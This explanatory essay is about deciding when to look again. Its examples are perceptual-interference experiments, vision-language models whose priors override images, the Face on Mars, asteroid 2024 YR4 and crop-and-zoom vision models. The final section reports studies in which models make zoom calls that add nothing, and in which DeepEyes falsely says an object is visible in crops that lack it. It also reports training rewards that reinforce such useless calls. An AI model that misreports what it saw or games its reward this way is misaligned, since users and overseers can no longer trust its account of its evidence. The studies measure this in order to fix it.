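Their model of misreading shows why. An agent receives a long series of clues about two interpretations, and misreads a fixed share of those that contradict the interpretation it currently favours. Suppose 75 of every 100 clues point the right way, but the agent favours the wrong interpretation and misreads a third of the clues against it. It then counts 50 clues for the wrong interpretation (25 misleading and 25 misread) and 50 against. If it misreads more than a third, further clues on average make it more confident in the wrong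 interpretation, and it may end up almost certain of it however many clues it receives. Rabin and Schrag think the blurred pictures show only the milder problem, in which people ignore the new evidence.

Other researchers doubted that guesses were to blame. Frederiksen (1965), in *The Role of Cognitive Factors in the Recognition of Ambiguous Visual Stimuli*, counted how many ideas people had about a picture while it was still very blurred. Those with many early ideas were more likely to recognise it early, the opposite of what one would expect if early wrong guesses got in the way. But people who were good at seeing a scattered pattern as one object also had many early ideas, so that ability could explain both the number of ideas and the early recognition. People with several ideas may also be less attached to each of them than people with only one.

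An experiment by Snodgrass and Hirshman is stronger evidence because it changed what some viewers knew about their guesses. Viewers had to name a fragmented picture at each stage as more of it appeared, and one group learned each time whether the guess was right. If the interference came from people holding on to wrong guesses, this feedback should have reduced it, but Snodgrass reports that it did not.

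In *Object Recognition's Garden Path*, Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues (2020) showed 40 students blurred line drawings that came into focus in up to five steps, with 15 seconds for each. The chance of a correct answer was 0.44 after a wrong guess and 0.43 after no guess. Writing down a wrong answer therefore did no detectable harm, although students who wrote nothing may still have had a guess in mind.

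Bernstein and colleagues found that the effect appears by the age of three. Children aged three to five and adults watched 48 drawings become clearer, starting either from the least clear version or from halfway. In every age group, people who started from the least clear version needed a clearer picture to name the drawing than those who started from halfway.

Bernstein and colleagues take this as support for Bruner and Potter's explanation, but their counts of wrong guesses fit it poorly. Interference from blurred and cropped pictures declined with age, yet the three-year-olds made the fewest wrong guesses aloud, an average of 5.6 compared with 11.6 for the five-year-olds. The experiment kept total viewing time equal, so each image stayed on the screen for 0.6 seconds in the long sequence and 1.2 seconds in the short one. Some of the apparent interference could come from having half as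 long to look at each image. That can't be the whole explanation of perceptual interference, because Rohrlich and colleagues found it with a fixed time for each image.

### Competing objects and wrong groupings

Snodgrass and colleagues built a neural network that produces interference without making an explicit guess. Each degraded view activates features that the pictured object shares with similar objects. After several such views, the similar objects are partly active too, so the correct one stands out less when the clearer view arrives. If people recognise pictures this way, a distraction between views should let the activation fade and reduce the interference. Arithmetic problems between views eliminated the interference, which favours the network over the explanation that wrong guesses cause it.

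Rohrlich and colleagues propose instead that the damage happens when a viewer first divides the picture into objects and background. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps coarse shapes, so viewers can easily group the parts wrongly and still feel confident. Their students mistook two suitcases for a camera and two cars for an insect. A viewer who sees one object where there are two can only guess wrong, and learning that a guess is wrong doesn't correct the grouping.

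To test this, they compared blur with kinds of damage that break up the coarse shapes.

| Damage to the picture | Time per view | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 15 seconds | Yes |
| Redrawn in large black squares | 15 seconds | Yes, but weaker |
| Blur, with other pictures between views | 15 seconds | Yes |
| Blur | 3 seconds | Yes |
| Most pieces missing | 3 seconds | None detected |
| Blur | 0.1 seconds | Yes |
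| Blur, followed by a scrambled image | 0.1 seconds | None detected |

The third result is hard to reconcile with fading activation, because the interference remained even when up to seven other pictures, and as much as 105 seconds, came between two views of the same object. The arithmetic experiment used fragmented pictures, so the network may be correct for those but not for blurred ones.

The grouping explanation also has problems. Pictures of several objects did not cause more interference than pictures of one, though Rohrlich and colleagues expected them to because they are easier to group wrongly. The scrambled image was meant to interrupt the brain's processing before a wrong grouping could take hold, but a direct comparison of the last two experiments in the table found no significant difference. Rohrlich and colleagues also acknowledge that a sharpening picture changes slightly everywhere,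 while a fragmented one gains whole new pieces, which might be easier to use. Bernstein and colleagues found strong interference with cropped pictures, which keep all the fine detail in the part they show.

The evidence as a whole is against the simplest version of Bruner and Potter's explanation, in which interference comes entirely from viewers holding on to an early guess. As a remedy, *Perception* suggests that analysts might suspend judgement for as long as possible while information comes in, which should work if the harm comes from committing to a guess. But if it comes from the way the viewer first organised the picture, an analyst who has watched from the beginning can be affected without having reached any judgement. Bringing in someone who has seen only the clearest picture would help in both cases.

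Further observation usually corrects the mistake too, if it goes on long enough. Bruner and Potter stopped before the pictures were fully in focus, but Bernstein and colleagues let the drawings become clear, and the adults eventually named 98.6% of them. After a bad start, those adults just needed more evidence to recognize a drawing.

### Images that contradict what a model expects

A vision-language model's expectations sometimes override what is in a picture, even the first picture it is given. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) call this *prior override*. In their example, a model shown a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder may answer "parrot" because it expects one.

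They tested eleven open models on about 400 such images each, using only images for which the model gave the expected answer when it couldn't see the picture. With the picture, the models gave the answer it showed 64% to 82% of the time. Vankadaru and DuTell then added blur or noise in steps and fitted a formula for the odds that the image's answer wins:

log(odds) = a log τ − bπ + c

Here τ = 1/(1 + σ²) is the clarity of an image with a blur of width σ. It is 1 for an unblurred image and approaches 0 as the blur grows. The strength of the prior, π, is how much the model favours the expected answer when given no image, compared with its average over all the items. The weights a and b measure how much each factor matters, and c is a constant.

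Terms that add to the log-odds multiply the odds, as likelihood ratios do. For the model LLaVA-1.5, a is 0.31 and b is 0.22. A blur of width 3 therefore multiplies the odds by 0.49, and a prior one unit stronger multiplies them by 0.80. The formula has no term for a combined effect of blur and prior, so the blur about halves the odds whether the prior is weak or strong. Adding one did not improve the predictions.

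Both weights were clearly positive for ten of the eleven models. For Gemma-3, the effect of the prior was uncertain. Clarity also mattered for three commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. In the tests that applied blur at the size the model receives, the strongest blur lowered the image's success rate by 20 to 48 percentage points. Blurring the full-size file often did much less, because the software removes most of the blur when it shrinks the file for the model.

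Most of the image's influence came from the object that contradicted the expectation. For example, blurring only the eagle lowers the model's preference for "eagle" over "parrot". Across the models, such edits reduced the log-odds of the image's answer relative to the expected one by 0.59 to 1.91. Greying out an area of the same size elsewhere changed the log-odds by at most 0.13.

Sharpening the object helped only when the image was blurred. In heavily blurred images, Vankadaru and DuTell put back the sharp version of the object and left the rest blurred. This raised the success rate by 10 to 35 points in all nine models they tested. In clear images, sharpening the object or increasing its contrast produced no reliable gain in any model. Cropping the image to the object lowered the success rate in eight of the nine, by up to 13 points.

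They also tried to correct the models by changing their internal processing. They found 20 attention heads, components that move information between parts of the input, that carry much of the image's evidence into the answer. Amplifying these heads threefold reversed 12% to 33% of the cases in which the prior had outweighed the image. On a second set of images, the same change also made too many correct answers wrong to be a general remedy.

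An agent can use these results to decide whether to look again. It can measure its prior by answering the question without the image, and check whether the image is blurred at the size it receives. If the prior is strong and the image is poor, a sharper view of the object will probably help more than usual. If the image is already clear, processing it again probably won't help.

But this is only a rough guide. On images that Vankadaru and DuTell kept out of the fit, clarity and prior strength together explain only 3% to 10% of the variation in which answer wins. Given one case where the image won and one where the prior won, the formula ranks them correctly 60% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The contradicting object may also not be as important in other settings. In a test of three models on ordinary photographs with yes-or-no questions, turning the object grey had no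 more effect than turning everything else grey.

### A strong prior or an earlier guess

The parrot and bull mistakes have different causes. A model that answers "parrot" had that expectation before it saw the picture, while a viewer who sees a bull instead of a puppy got the idea from an earlier view of the same picture. Vankadaru and DuTell tested for the first kind of mistake by comparing models' answers to different versions of an image. They did not test whether seeing a blurred version first changes the answer to a sharp one.

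Knowing the answer in advance can also affect what people say they see. In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues showed viewers a clear drawing and then degraded it until they said they could no longer see the object. Children said they could still see it at levels of degradation where they could not identify similar drawings that were becoming clearer. Adults did not, perhaps because several of them tried to answer as if they didn't know what the object was.

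To test a model for persistence, an experimenter would show several copies of it the same final picture and change only what came before. One copy would see just the sharp picture. A second would see a blurred version earlier in the same conversation, and a third would also write down a guess before the sharp version arrived. If the third did worse than the second, the written guess would explain the difference. If the second and third did equally badly, the blurred picture would be enough to cause the problem, and asking the model to withhold its guess would not help. Starting a new conversation with only the sharp picture would remove both influences, which is much easier than finding a person who hasn't seen the earlier views.

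## The Face on Mars and asteroid 2024 YR4

The pictures in Bruner and Potter's experiment sharpened within about two minutes. Astronomers may have to wait years for a sharper view, and often can't choose when they get it. Better pictures showed that a hill on Mars that looked like a face was an ordinary hill, and better measurements of asteroid 2024 YR4 ruled out an impact, first on Earth and then on the Moon.

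### A hill that looked like a face

On 25 July 1976, NASA's Viking 1 orbiter photographed Cydonia, a region of Mars where mission scientists hoped to find a landing site for Viking 2. In the picture, a hill about 1.5 km across looked like a human face.

Each pixel of that picture covers about 47 metres of ground. The best Viking picture of the hill, taken later, has 43 metres per pixel. NASA's *Unmasking the Face on Mars* (2001) gives a rule of thumb that a viewer can make out objects about three pixels across, so nothing smaller than about 130 metres would be recognisable. The hill was only about 35 pixels wide. The sun was about 20 degrees above the horizon and cast long shadows, and errors in the radio transmission left specks of missing data. According to JPL's *Geologic 'Face on Mars' Formation* (1998), from the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, these specks form part of one eye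 and the nostrils.

NASA published the picture six days later, hoping to interest the public in Mars. The caption, in NASA's *The 'Face on Mars'* (1976), described an eroded rock formation with shadows "giving the illusion of eyes, nose and mouth". NASA had committed to a natural explanation within a week, based on a poor picture. JPL's *Highest-Resolution View of "Face on Mars"* describes the hill as one of thousands in the area. The commitment was still reasonable, because it is not very surprising that one of so many irregular hills looks like a face in low sunlight.

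Not everyone agreed. Several years later, Vincent DiPietro and Gregory Molenaar, two computer engineers at a NASA centre, found the pictures again in the archives. Carlotto's *The Face on Mars* describes a series of independent investigations that followed. The writer Richard Hoagland argued that the face and some nearby hills were the ruins of a Martian civilisation.

Michael Malin, who led the camera team for NASA's next Mars orbiter, sets out the case for an artificial origin and the case against it in *Observations of the "Face on Mars" and similar features* (1995). Supporters of an artificial origin pointed to the resemblance to a face, to nearby hills that looked like pyramids, and to angles and distances that seemed too exact to be natural. For example, they put one "pyramid" at a latitude of 40.868 degrees, the angle whose tangent is e/π. But maps of Mars at the time could be wrong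 by 0.1 to 0.2 degrees, and two ways of locating the hill gave positions nearly 17 km apart, seven times its size. Supporters also had a second formula, which gave 40.893 degrees, still within the hill. Someone who can try many formulas and accept any result that lands on the hill will probably find a match whether or not anybody built it, so the likelihood ratio of such a match is close to 1.

Supporters also tried to extract more information from the old pictures by processing them. Malin Space Science Systems' *Processing the Viking Orbiter Images* (1995) shows how this gave the face "teeth" in a tabloid newspaper. Filling in missing data increased the contrast near the mouth. A sharpening filter then made a few pixels much brighter than their neighbours, and enlarging the picture blended those pixels into a row of teeth. Processing can make existing information easier to see, but it can't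 replace a new observation.

### What sharper pictures should have shown

Supporters wanted the new orbiter, Mars Global Surveyor, to photograph the hill because they expected high resolution to prove it was artificial. This was a fair test. A face made of shadows and missing data should disappear when the light changes and the detail improves. But anyone who carved a hill 1.5 km wide would have had to shape parts of it much smaller than 130 metres, so a sharper picture should show more signs of work, such as straight edges, cut surfaces or matching details on both sides. Erosion rarely produces all of these together, so finding them would be strong evidence for builders, and failing to find them would count against the idea.

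Most planetary scientists did not expect the picture to change their minds, so for them it had little value of information. Malin planned to take it anyway, because the public was interested and the region's geology was worth studying. Aiming was difficult because the camera had no pointing mechanism of its own and photographed a strip only 3 km wide, while the spacecraft's predicted position could be off by more than 7 km to either side.

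| Date | Ground per pixel | Width of the hill | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 1976 | 47 m | 32 pixels | Low sun, missing data |
| 5 April 1998 | 4.3 m | 350 pixels | Low sun, winter haze |
| 8 April 2001 | 1.56 m | 960 pixels | Cloudless summer day |
| 5 April 2007 | 0.3 m | 5,000 pixels | Mid-afternoon light |

The 1998 picture showed a natural-looking hill. According to NASA, some supporters replied that haze might have hidden the alien markings. Others published their own processed versions of the new picture, daviddarling.info's *"Face" on Mars* notes. There was haze when the picture was taken, and Malin Space Science Systems' *Mars Orbiter Camera Views the "Face on Mars"* (1998) reports winter clouds over much of the northern hemisphere and low contrast in the raw image. Malin had warned three years earlier that the weather might hide the ground.

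However, haze can only weaken the evidence against an artificial origin. Suppose that a clear picture would show signs of construction on an artificial hill 90% of the time and a hazy picture only 50% of the time, and that a natural hill never shows any. A clear picture without such signs then divides the odds of an artificial origin by ten, and a hazy one by two. Even the hazy picture should therefore have made supporters less confident. Their objection did at least imply that the next step was to look again on a clear day.

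NASA took a new picture of the hill in 2001, rolling the spacecraft about 25 degrees to point the camera at it. Jim Garvin, the chief scientist of NASA's Mars Exploration Program, said the picture would have shown aircraft on the ground or even small shacks if any had been there. It showed a mesa, a steep-sided hill with a flat top.

The spacecraft also carried a laser that measured the height of the ground. The hill's height, volume and proportions were similar to those of its neighbours, and a three-dimensional map of it showed no eyes, nose or mouth. The laser could not detect features smaller than about 150 metres across, but its measurements don't depend on sunlight, so the shadows that misled viewers of the photographs could not have affected them. In 2007 a newer orbiter photographed the hill sharply enough to show objects about 90 centimetres across, and *Popular Landform in Cydonia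 Region* (McEwen, 2007) again describes an eroded mesa.

### The asteroid that might have hit Earth

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It is about 60 metres wide, big enough to devastate a city. By late January 2025, astronomers gave it more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a notice at the 1% level, according to its *2024 YR4* (2026).

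The European Space Agency (ESA) put the probability that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth at 1.2% on 29 January and 1.8% on 6 February. Popular Science's *How do scientists calculate the probability that an asteroid could hit Earth?* reports that the probability was 3.1% on 18 February, 1.5% a day later and 0.004% on 24 February. The 3.1% figure was the highest ever recorded for an asteroid wider than 30 metres.

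ESA said in early February that 2024 YR4's chance of impact would probably rise and then fall, as it had for earlier asteroids. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) describes this pattern as typical.

### Why the probability rises and then collapses

After a few nights of observations, astronomers know only a range of places where the asteroid might pass. We can plot these places on a line with Earth's center at zero. The asteroid hits if it passes within 8,200 km of zero, which is more than Earth's radius because gravity pulls in some asteroids that would otherwise narrowly miss. The target is therefore 16,400 km wide.

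Suppose the asteroid will really pass at −281,000 km, about where 2024 YR4 will pass on this line. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every point in the range is equally likely. As long as the range includes the whole target, the probability of impact is 16,400 km divided by the width of the range.

| Possible positions (km) | Width of the range (km) | Probability of impact |
|---|---|---|
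| −1,100,000 to 540,000 | 1,640,000 | 1.0% |
| −600,000 to 220,000 | 820,000 | 2.0% |
| −480,000 to 50,000 | 530,000 | 3.1% |
| −380,000 to −180,000 | 200,000 | 0 |

The ranges are invented, and real ones are bell-shaped instead of flat, but the same thing happens. The asteroid's path never changes. Each of the first three ranges includes Earth, and as the range shrinks, Earth takes up a larger share of it. The fourth range doesn't include Earth, so the probability drops to zero.

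The rise is a correct response to the evidence, since the new observations have ruled out many paths that miss Earth and none that hit it. But it is no reason to expect a further rise. Suppose the probability is 1% and the next observations will halve the range. About half the time, Earth will still be inside the range and the probability will double to 2%. Otherwise the probability will fall to zero, so the average is still 1%. If astronomers could predict that the probability would go up on average, they should have raised it already.

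If an asteroid were going to hit, its impact probability would also rise from 1% to 3%, and then keep rising. Officials therefore can't dismiss a rising probability just because earlier asteroids with rising probabilities missed. At 3.1%, there is still a 3.1% chance that further observations will show the asteroid is going to hit.

### The asteroid that might have hit the Moon

The observations that ruled out an impact with Earth left an impact with the Moon possible. After the last measurements in May 2025, the asteroid had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. By then it was too faint for any telescope on the ground to observe again until 2028.

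*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the real figures on the same line. The predicted position of the asteroid's pass from the 2025 observations was −269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. The asteroid would hit the Moon if it passed between −260,500 and −257,870 km. About 4.2% of a bell curve with that centre and width falls in that range.

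The team found the asteroid again with the James Webb Space Telescope on 18 and 26 February 2026. The new predicted position was −280,610 km, with a standard deviation of 720 km, so the nearest position that would lead to an impact was now 28 standard deviations away. The asteroid will miss the centre of the Moon by about 22,900 km.

The new position was only half a standard deviation from the old prediction, so the earlier 4.3% was a fair summary of much less precise data. The new observations were likely to be close to decisive whatever they showed. Based on the old bell curve, they had about an 89% chance of putting the asteroid's predicted path more than three standard deviations clear of the Moon. If the asteroid had instead been heading for the middle of the impact zone, observations this precise would have raised the probability of impact to about 93%.

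### How long could mission planners wait?

An impact on the Moon could have thrown debris towards Earth. Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025), in *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, cite an estimate that satellites in low orbit might face up to 1,000 times the usual number of tiny meteoroids for a few days. The amount of debris reaching Earth would depend on where the asteroid struck. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) gives an overall chance of about 1% that the asteroid would hit the Moon and send a large share of the debris to Earth.

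Barbee and colleagues studied possible space missions to 2024 YR4 and found that gently pushing it off course was impractical. A lighter asteroid breaks apart more easily when pushed, and this one's mass could be anywhere from 51 million to 711 million kilograms. A push in November 2028 strong enough to move it across the whole impact zone would change its speed by 0.22 centimetres per second. That was within their safety limit for an asteroid of middling mass, but above the limit of 0.18 for the lightest plausible one. A scouting mission could not have measured the mass in time to design the spacecraft that would push it. To push the asteroid with a nuclear device, a spacecraft would first have to match its orbit, and every suitable launch was in late 2028. That left three years to build a type of spacecraft that usually takes at least five.

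The alternative was to shatter the asteroid into pieces no more than 10 metres wide with a high-speed impact or a nuclear explosion. These missions could launch later, but the spacecraft would still take years to build.

| Mission | Launch | Years left in March 2026 | Years left in June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout that flies past | December 2028 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Scout that stays alongside | November 2029 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
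| Ramming, first launch | April 2030 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Nuclear, first launch | December 2030 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Nuclear, backup launch | October 2031 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Ramming, backup launch | April 2032 | 6.1 | 3.8 |

Ground telescopes could next have seen the asteroid in about June 2028. Barbee and colleagues planned on three years to build the flyby scout, about four for the other scout and about four and a half for the ramming spacecraft. If NASA had waited until June 2028 to decide, it would have been too late to build either scout on those schedules. Even the last launch date for the ramming spacecraft would have left less time than planned to build it, and no second chance if it failed.

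NASA could also have diverted a spacecraft that was already flying. The Psyche probe would have had to change course by about July 2026, and OSIRIS-APEX between September 2026 and June 2027. Diverting either one would have meant giving up its main mission, a long visit to another asteroid. Results from February 2026 would have arrived in time for both decisions, but results from 2028 would have come too late for either.

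Starting to build before astronomers knew whether the asteroid would hit would have kept these options open, but there was a 96% chance that it would miss. By the threshold formula from the bridge example, acting on a probability of 4.3% makes sense only if the benefit of acting when necessary is at least 22 times the cost of acting unnecessarily. If only the 1% chance of heavy debris matters, the benefit has to be at least 99 times the cost. These ratios overstate the case against starting early, because planners could cancel a mission partway through, and a scout would have been scientifically useful even if the asteroid missed. It is hard to say whether 4.3% would have been enough. In Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026), Kathryn Kumamoto, who heads a planetary defence programme, says there was "a reasonable chance" of an attempt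 to stop the asteroid if the threat to satellites had proved substantial.

The Webb observations, eight exposures of about an hour each, made it unnecessary to answer that question. They saved NASA the cost of an unneeded mission if it would otherwise have started building one, and if it would otherwise have waited, they gave it a 4% chance of learning two years earlier that an impact was coming.

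The team could measure the asteroid's position only when the asteroid was bright enough and several stars with well-known positions were in the same small field of view. In 2026 this happened only on 18 and 26 February, and some exposures on 18 February contained just two usable stars. De Wit and colleagues have since found that one star may be enough, so future observations of this kind may not need such narrow windows. Barbee and colleagues had warned that Webb might not find the asteroid, and had expected a successful observation to change the probability without settling the question.

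While the estimated chance of the asteroid hitting the Moon was still 4%, Deen and Lam searched old survey images and found what may be the asteroid in pictures from 2016 (*2024 YR4*, 2026). If they are right, it will pass about 22,000 km from the centre of the Moon, which agrees with the Webb result. A search like this needs no new telescope time and can be done at any time. But the asteroid is very faint in the old images, and Deen and Lam expected to need the 2028 observations for confirmation.

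De Wit and colleagues calculated that a smaller asteroid on the same orbit, about 10 metres wide, would have become too faint for telescopes on the ground even sooner, in early February 2025, while its probability of hitting Earth was still above 1%. Webb could have followed it well into March and ruled out the impact.

The Face on Mars had no such deadline. The hill would still be there later and nobody had to act on the answer, so waiting 22 years for a second look did little harm. Supporters of an artificial origin also never specified which signs of work they expected or where, which made it easier to blame the haze when none appeared. The possibility of a Moon impact was much easier to test, because it required the asteroid to be at a particular place in Webb's images, and the asteroid was about 22 pixels away from that place.

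## Vision models that can zoom in

Astronomers had to wait months or years for sharper views of the Martian hill and 2024 YR4. A vision-language model can often get a sharper view immediately, because an image file usually contains more detail than the model takes in. In *crop-and-zoom*, the model calls a tool to enlarge part of an image it already has.

### How the loop works

Suppose a user sends a street photograph 4,000 pixels wide and asks what is written on a distant sign. To save computation, software first shrinks the photograph, say to 1,000 pixels wide. A sign that was 60 pixels wide is now 15 pixels wide, too small to read. The model writes that it needs to check the sign and gives four numbers that mark the edges of a box around it. The software cuts that box out of the original file and returns it as a second image, in which the sign is at least 60 pixels wide. The model then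 requests another box or answers. Unlike a robot that moves its camera, the model can't see behind objects or outside the frame.

The method became popular through o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI introduced in April 2025, according to *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A common test is V*, a 2024 benchmark of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs.

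Most of these models learn to zoom by reinforcement learning. For each training question, the model makes a group of attempts, often eight, each with its own crops and answer. An attempt earns a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The usual method, group relative policy optimisation, converts the reward into a score:

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in high-scoring attempts, including its zoom requests, and less likely to write what it wrote in low-scoring ones. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

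Models with no practice at zooming do it badly. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (Helm and Gurevych, 2026) found that the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 72% of V* questions correctly without a zoom tool and 16% with one. If training rewards only correct answers, such a model soon stops zooming, because its attempts without the tool score higher. Some developers therefore first train the model to imitate worked examples, as Mini-o3's developers did. DeepEyes's developers gave the model extra reward for zooming when its answer was correct.

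### Replacing the crops

A model that zooms in and then answers correctly may not have needed the crop, or may have ignored it. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (August 2026), Wang, Peng and colleagues tested six open models on five benchmarks to find out how much the crops contributed.

The first test compared each model's accuracy with the zoom tool on and off. The tool's effect ranged from a loss of 3.7 percentage points to a gain of 21.3, which Mini-o3 achieved on VisualProbe, a benchmark with very small targets. The second test left the tool on but replaced every crop with one of the same shape from a random place in the same image. Each model could make up to 12 calls per question.

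| Model | V* accuracy, tool off | Tool on | Random crops | Calls per question, normal and random crops | Used all calls with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0, 1.0 | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0.9, 0.9 | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.1, 0.1 | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 1.1, 6.5 | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 1.1, 6.5 | 59.2% |
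| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 2.1, 9.1 | 84.8% |

DeepEyes zoomed about once per question and did just as well with random crops, answering one more of the 191 questions correctly. Thyme's results also changed little, but this is weaker evidence because Thyme rarely zoomed.

Mini-o3 and the two Qwen models often detected that a crop didn't show what they had requested. They kept requesting new crops until they ran out of calls, and a run without an answer counted as wrong. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer once their calls ran out, accuracy rose to 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 36.6% for Mini-o3. The researchers consider the remaining loss in accuracy consistent with missing visual evidence, though they allow that other reactions may contribute.

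Missing evidence can't explain most of the drop, because the models still had the whole photograph and scored 82% to 84% with the tool off. The irrelevant crops must have made them worse at using what they already had, so this test measures how a model copes with a faulty tool as well as how much it relies on a working one. The effect also depends on the kind of fault. When the tool returned plain black images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8%, twice its score with random crops. In one such run, it attributed the blank image to a technical problem and answered from the original photograph. Mini-o3 did even worse with black images, at 13.6%.

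### Visual evidence gain

The third test replaces a single crop and keeps everything before it the same. Wang and colleagues stop the model and read off the probability it gives to each answer option. The gap g is the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one. The *visual evidence gain* of a crop is

gain = g(after the real crop) − g(after a random crop)

Suppose the gap is 0.40 before a zoom, and rises to 0.85 with the real crop or 0.55 with a random one. The real crop adds 0.45, but 0.15 of that would have come from any crop, so the visual evidence gain is 0.30.

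| Model | Average rise in the gap, real crop | Random crop | Visual evidence gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

DeepEyes became much more confident in the correct answer after zooming, but nearly 90% of the increase also occurred with an irrelevant crop. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's first crop with one that didn't contain the object in question, and DeepEyes still reported the object as visible 98.8% of the time. CodeV, which was rewarded in training for zooming in on the right place, made the opposite mistake, reporting the object as not visible 87.9% of the time when it was in the crop.

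In 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls, the gap was already above 0.95 before the zoom, and the crop added almost nothing. In the other calls, the average gain was 0.55. A crop has no value of information if it can't change the answer, so the model could have skipped most of its zooms. But the gap is calculated from the correct answer, which the model doesn't have. A stopping rule would have to use the model's confidence instead, which can be high even when its answer is wrong.

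Wang and colleagues use these measurements to identify two failures. In *calling without looking*, the gap was above 0.95 before the first zoom, or no crop in the run had a gain of at least 0.01. In *looking without planning*, at least one crop was informative, but the model either kept zooming after the gap had passed 0.95 or used up its calls.

| Model | No zoom | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Well-used zooms |
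|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% |

The runs with well-used zooms account for all of Qwen3-VL-8B's improvement on V* and for 3.3 points of Mini-o3's 5.5-point improvement. This is partly true by definition, since a run's zooms count as well used only if some crop moved the model towards the correct answer.

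Mini-o3's later crops helped less than its early ones. The average gain fell from 0.10 for the first crop to 0.01 for the fourth and later ones, while the share of crops that clearly pushed the model away from the correct answer rose from 11% to 21%. This suggests stopping after two or three crops, but the model takes more crops on harder questions, which may explain some of the decline.

### Does the reward cause the problem?

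Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the models zoom badly because training rewards only the final answer. Suppose a model needs to zoom in to read the sign on one attempt, but on another it zooms when it could have answered without the crop. If both answers are right, they get the same reward, so training reinforces the useless zoom as much as the useful one. To test this hypothesis, Wang and colleagues propose training copies of one model on the same data and varying only the reward.

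A month later, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported a similar experiment in *When Should a VLM Look?* They compared the model's performance when it answered at once, saw the real crop, or saw random crops of the same size. A zoom was *needed* if the real crop gave the correct answer a higher probability than answering at once, and *used* if the real crop did better than random crops. A zoom that failed either test was *spurious*. One copy of the model was rewarded only for correct answers. Another also received a bonus for each zoom that passed both tests and a small penalty for each spurious one.

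| Model | V* accuracy | Calls per question | Spurious calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.7% | 2.68 | 88.2% |
| Reward for the answer only | 80.1% | 1.84 | 82.1% |
| Bonus and charge added | 89.5% | 1.78 | 31.4% |

The reward clearly matters, but the model was already making useless zooms after imitating worked examples, and rewarding only the answer slightly reduced their share. The last column is biased toward the new reward because Peng and colleagues trained that copy on the same two tests. In a separate check that avoids this problem, they stopped each model at its first zoom and compared its accuracy with the real crop and with no crop. The crop lowered accuracy by 1.1 points for the model rewarded only for answers and raised it by 6.8 points for the model trained with the new reward.

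DeepEyes did get worse during training. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues repeated its training, its rate of false claims to see the object rose from 51.7% to 100%, while its accuracy on V* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. They blame the training questions, because the model learned to answer more of them from the whole image and could then ignore the crop and still be correct. But DeepEyes also earned its bonus for any zoom in a correct attempt, whether or not the zoom was needed, so it isn't a clean example of rewarding only the answer.

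### Charging for each zoom

If a model zooms too often, training can penalize each zoom, as the bridge example penalizes each photograph, but the penalty is harder to set in training than in a calculation. In one of Peng and colleagues' experiments, a penalty of 0.05 per unverified zoom, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer, reduced the model's zooming from 2.68 calls per question to 0.78 and its accuracy on V* from 71.7% to 62.8%.

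Dividing by the standard deviation probably caused this. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, four with one useless zoom and four with two. Their rewards are 0.95 and 0.90, with an average of 0.925 and a standard deviation of 0.025, so their scores are +1 and −1. Four right answers and four wrong ones would get the same scores. One extra zoom therefore counts as much as a wrong answer, and this would be true even with a penalty of 0.0001. In their main method, Peng and colleagues score the answer and the penalty separately and don't divide the penalty, so an extra useless zoom lowers the score by only 0.05. With that method, the model still made an average of 1.78 calls per question. The two versions also differ in another detail of the scoring, so the division may not explain the whole difference.

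A bonus for answering without the zoom tool can make a model zoom even less. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues gave this bonus on questions that the model could already answer reliably without zooming. When they did so without also selecting the training questions, the model used the tool in fewer than 1% of attempts by the 24th of 40 training steps.

### Charging only for redundant crops

A fixed penalty for zooming is imprecise because questions differ so much in whether zooming helps. In *R²*, Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-8B several times on each question, with and without zooming. At most 12.44% of the questions on any of seven benchmarks clearly benefited from zooming. On V*, the model reliably answered 63% of the questions without it.

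The method also labels individual crops as redundant. It takes the text the model wrote after a crop and calculates how likely the model would have been to write the same text after a random crop. If the real crop makes little difference, it is probably redundant. Training then favours the correct attempts with fewer redundant crops and penalises every zoom on questions that don't need the tool.

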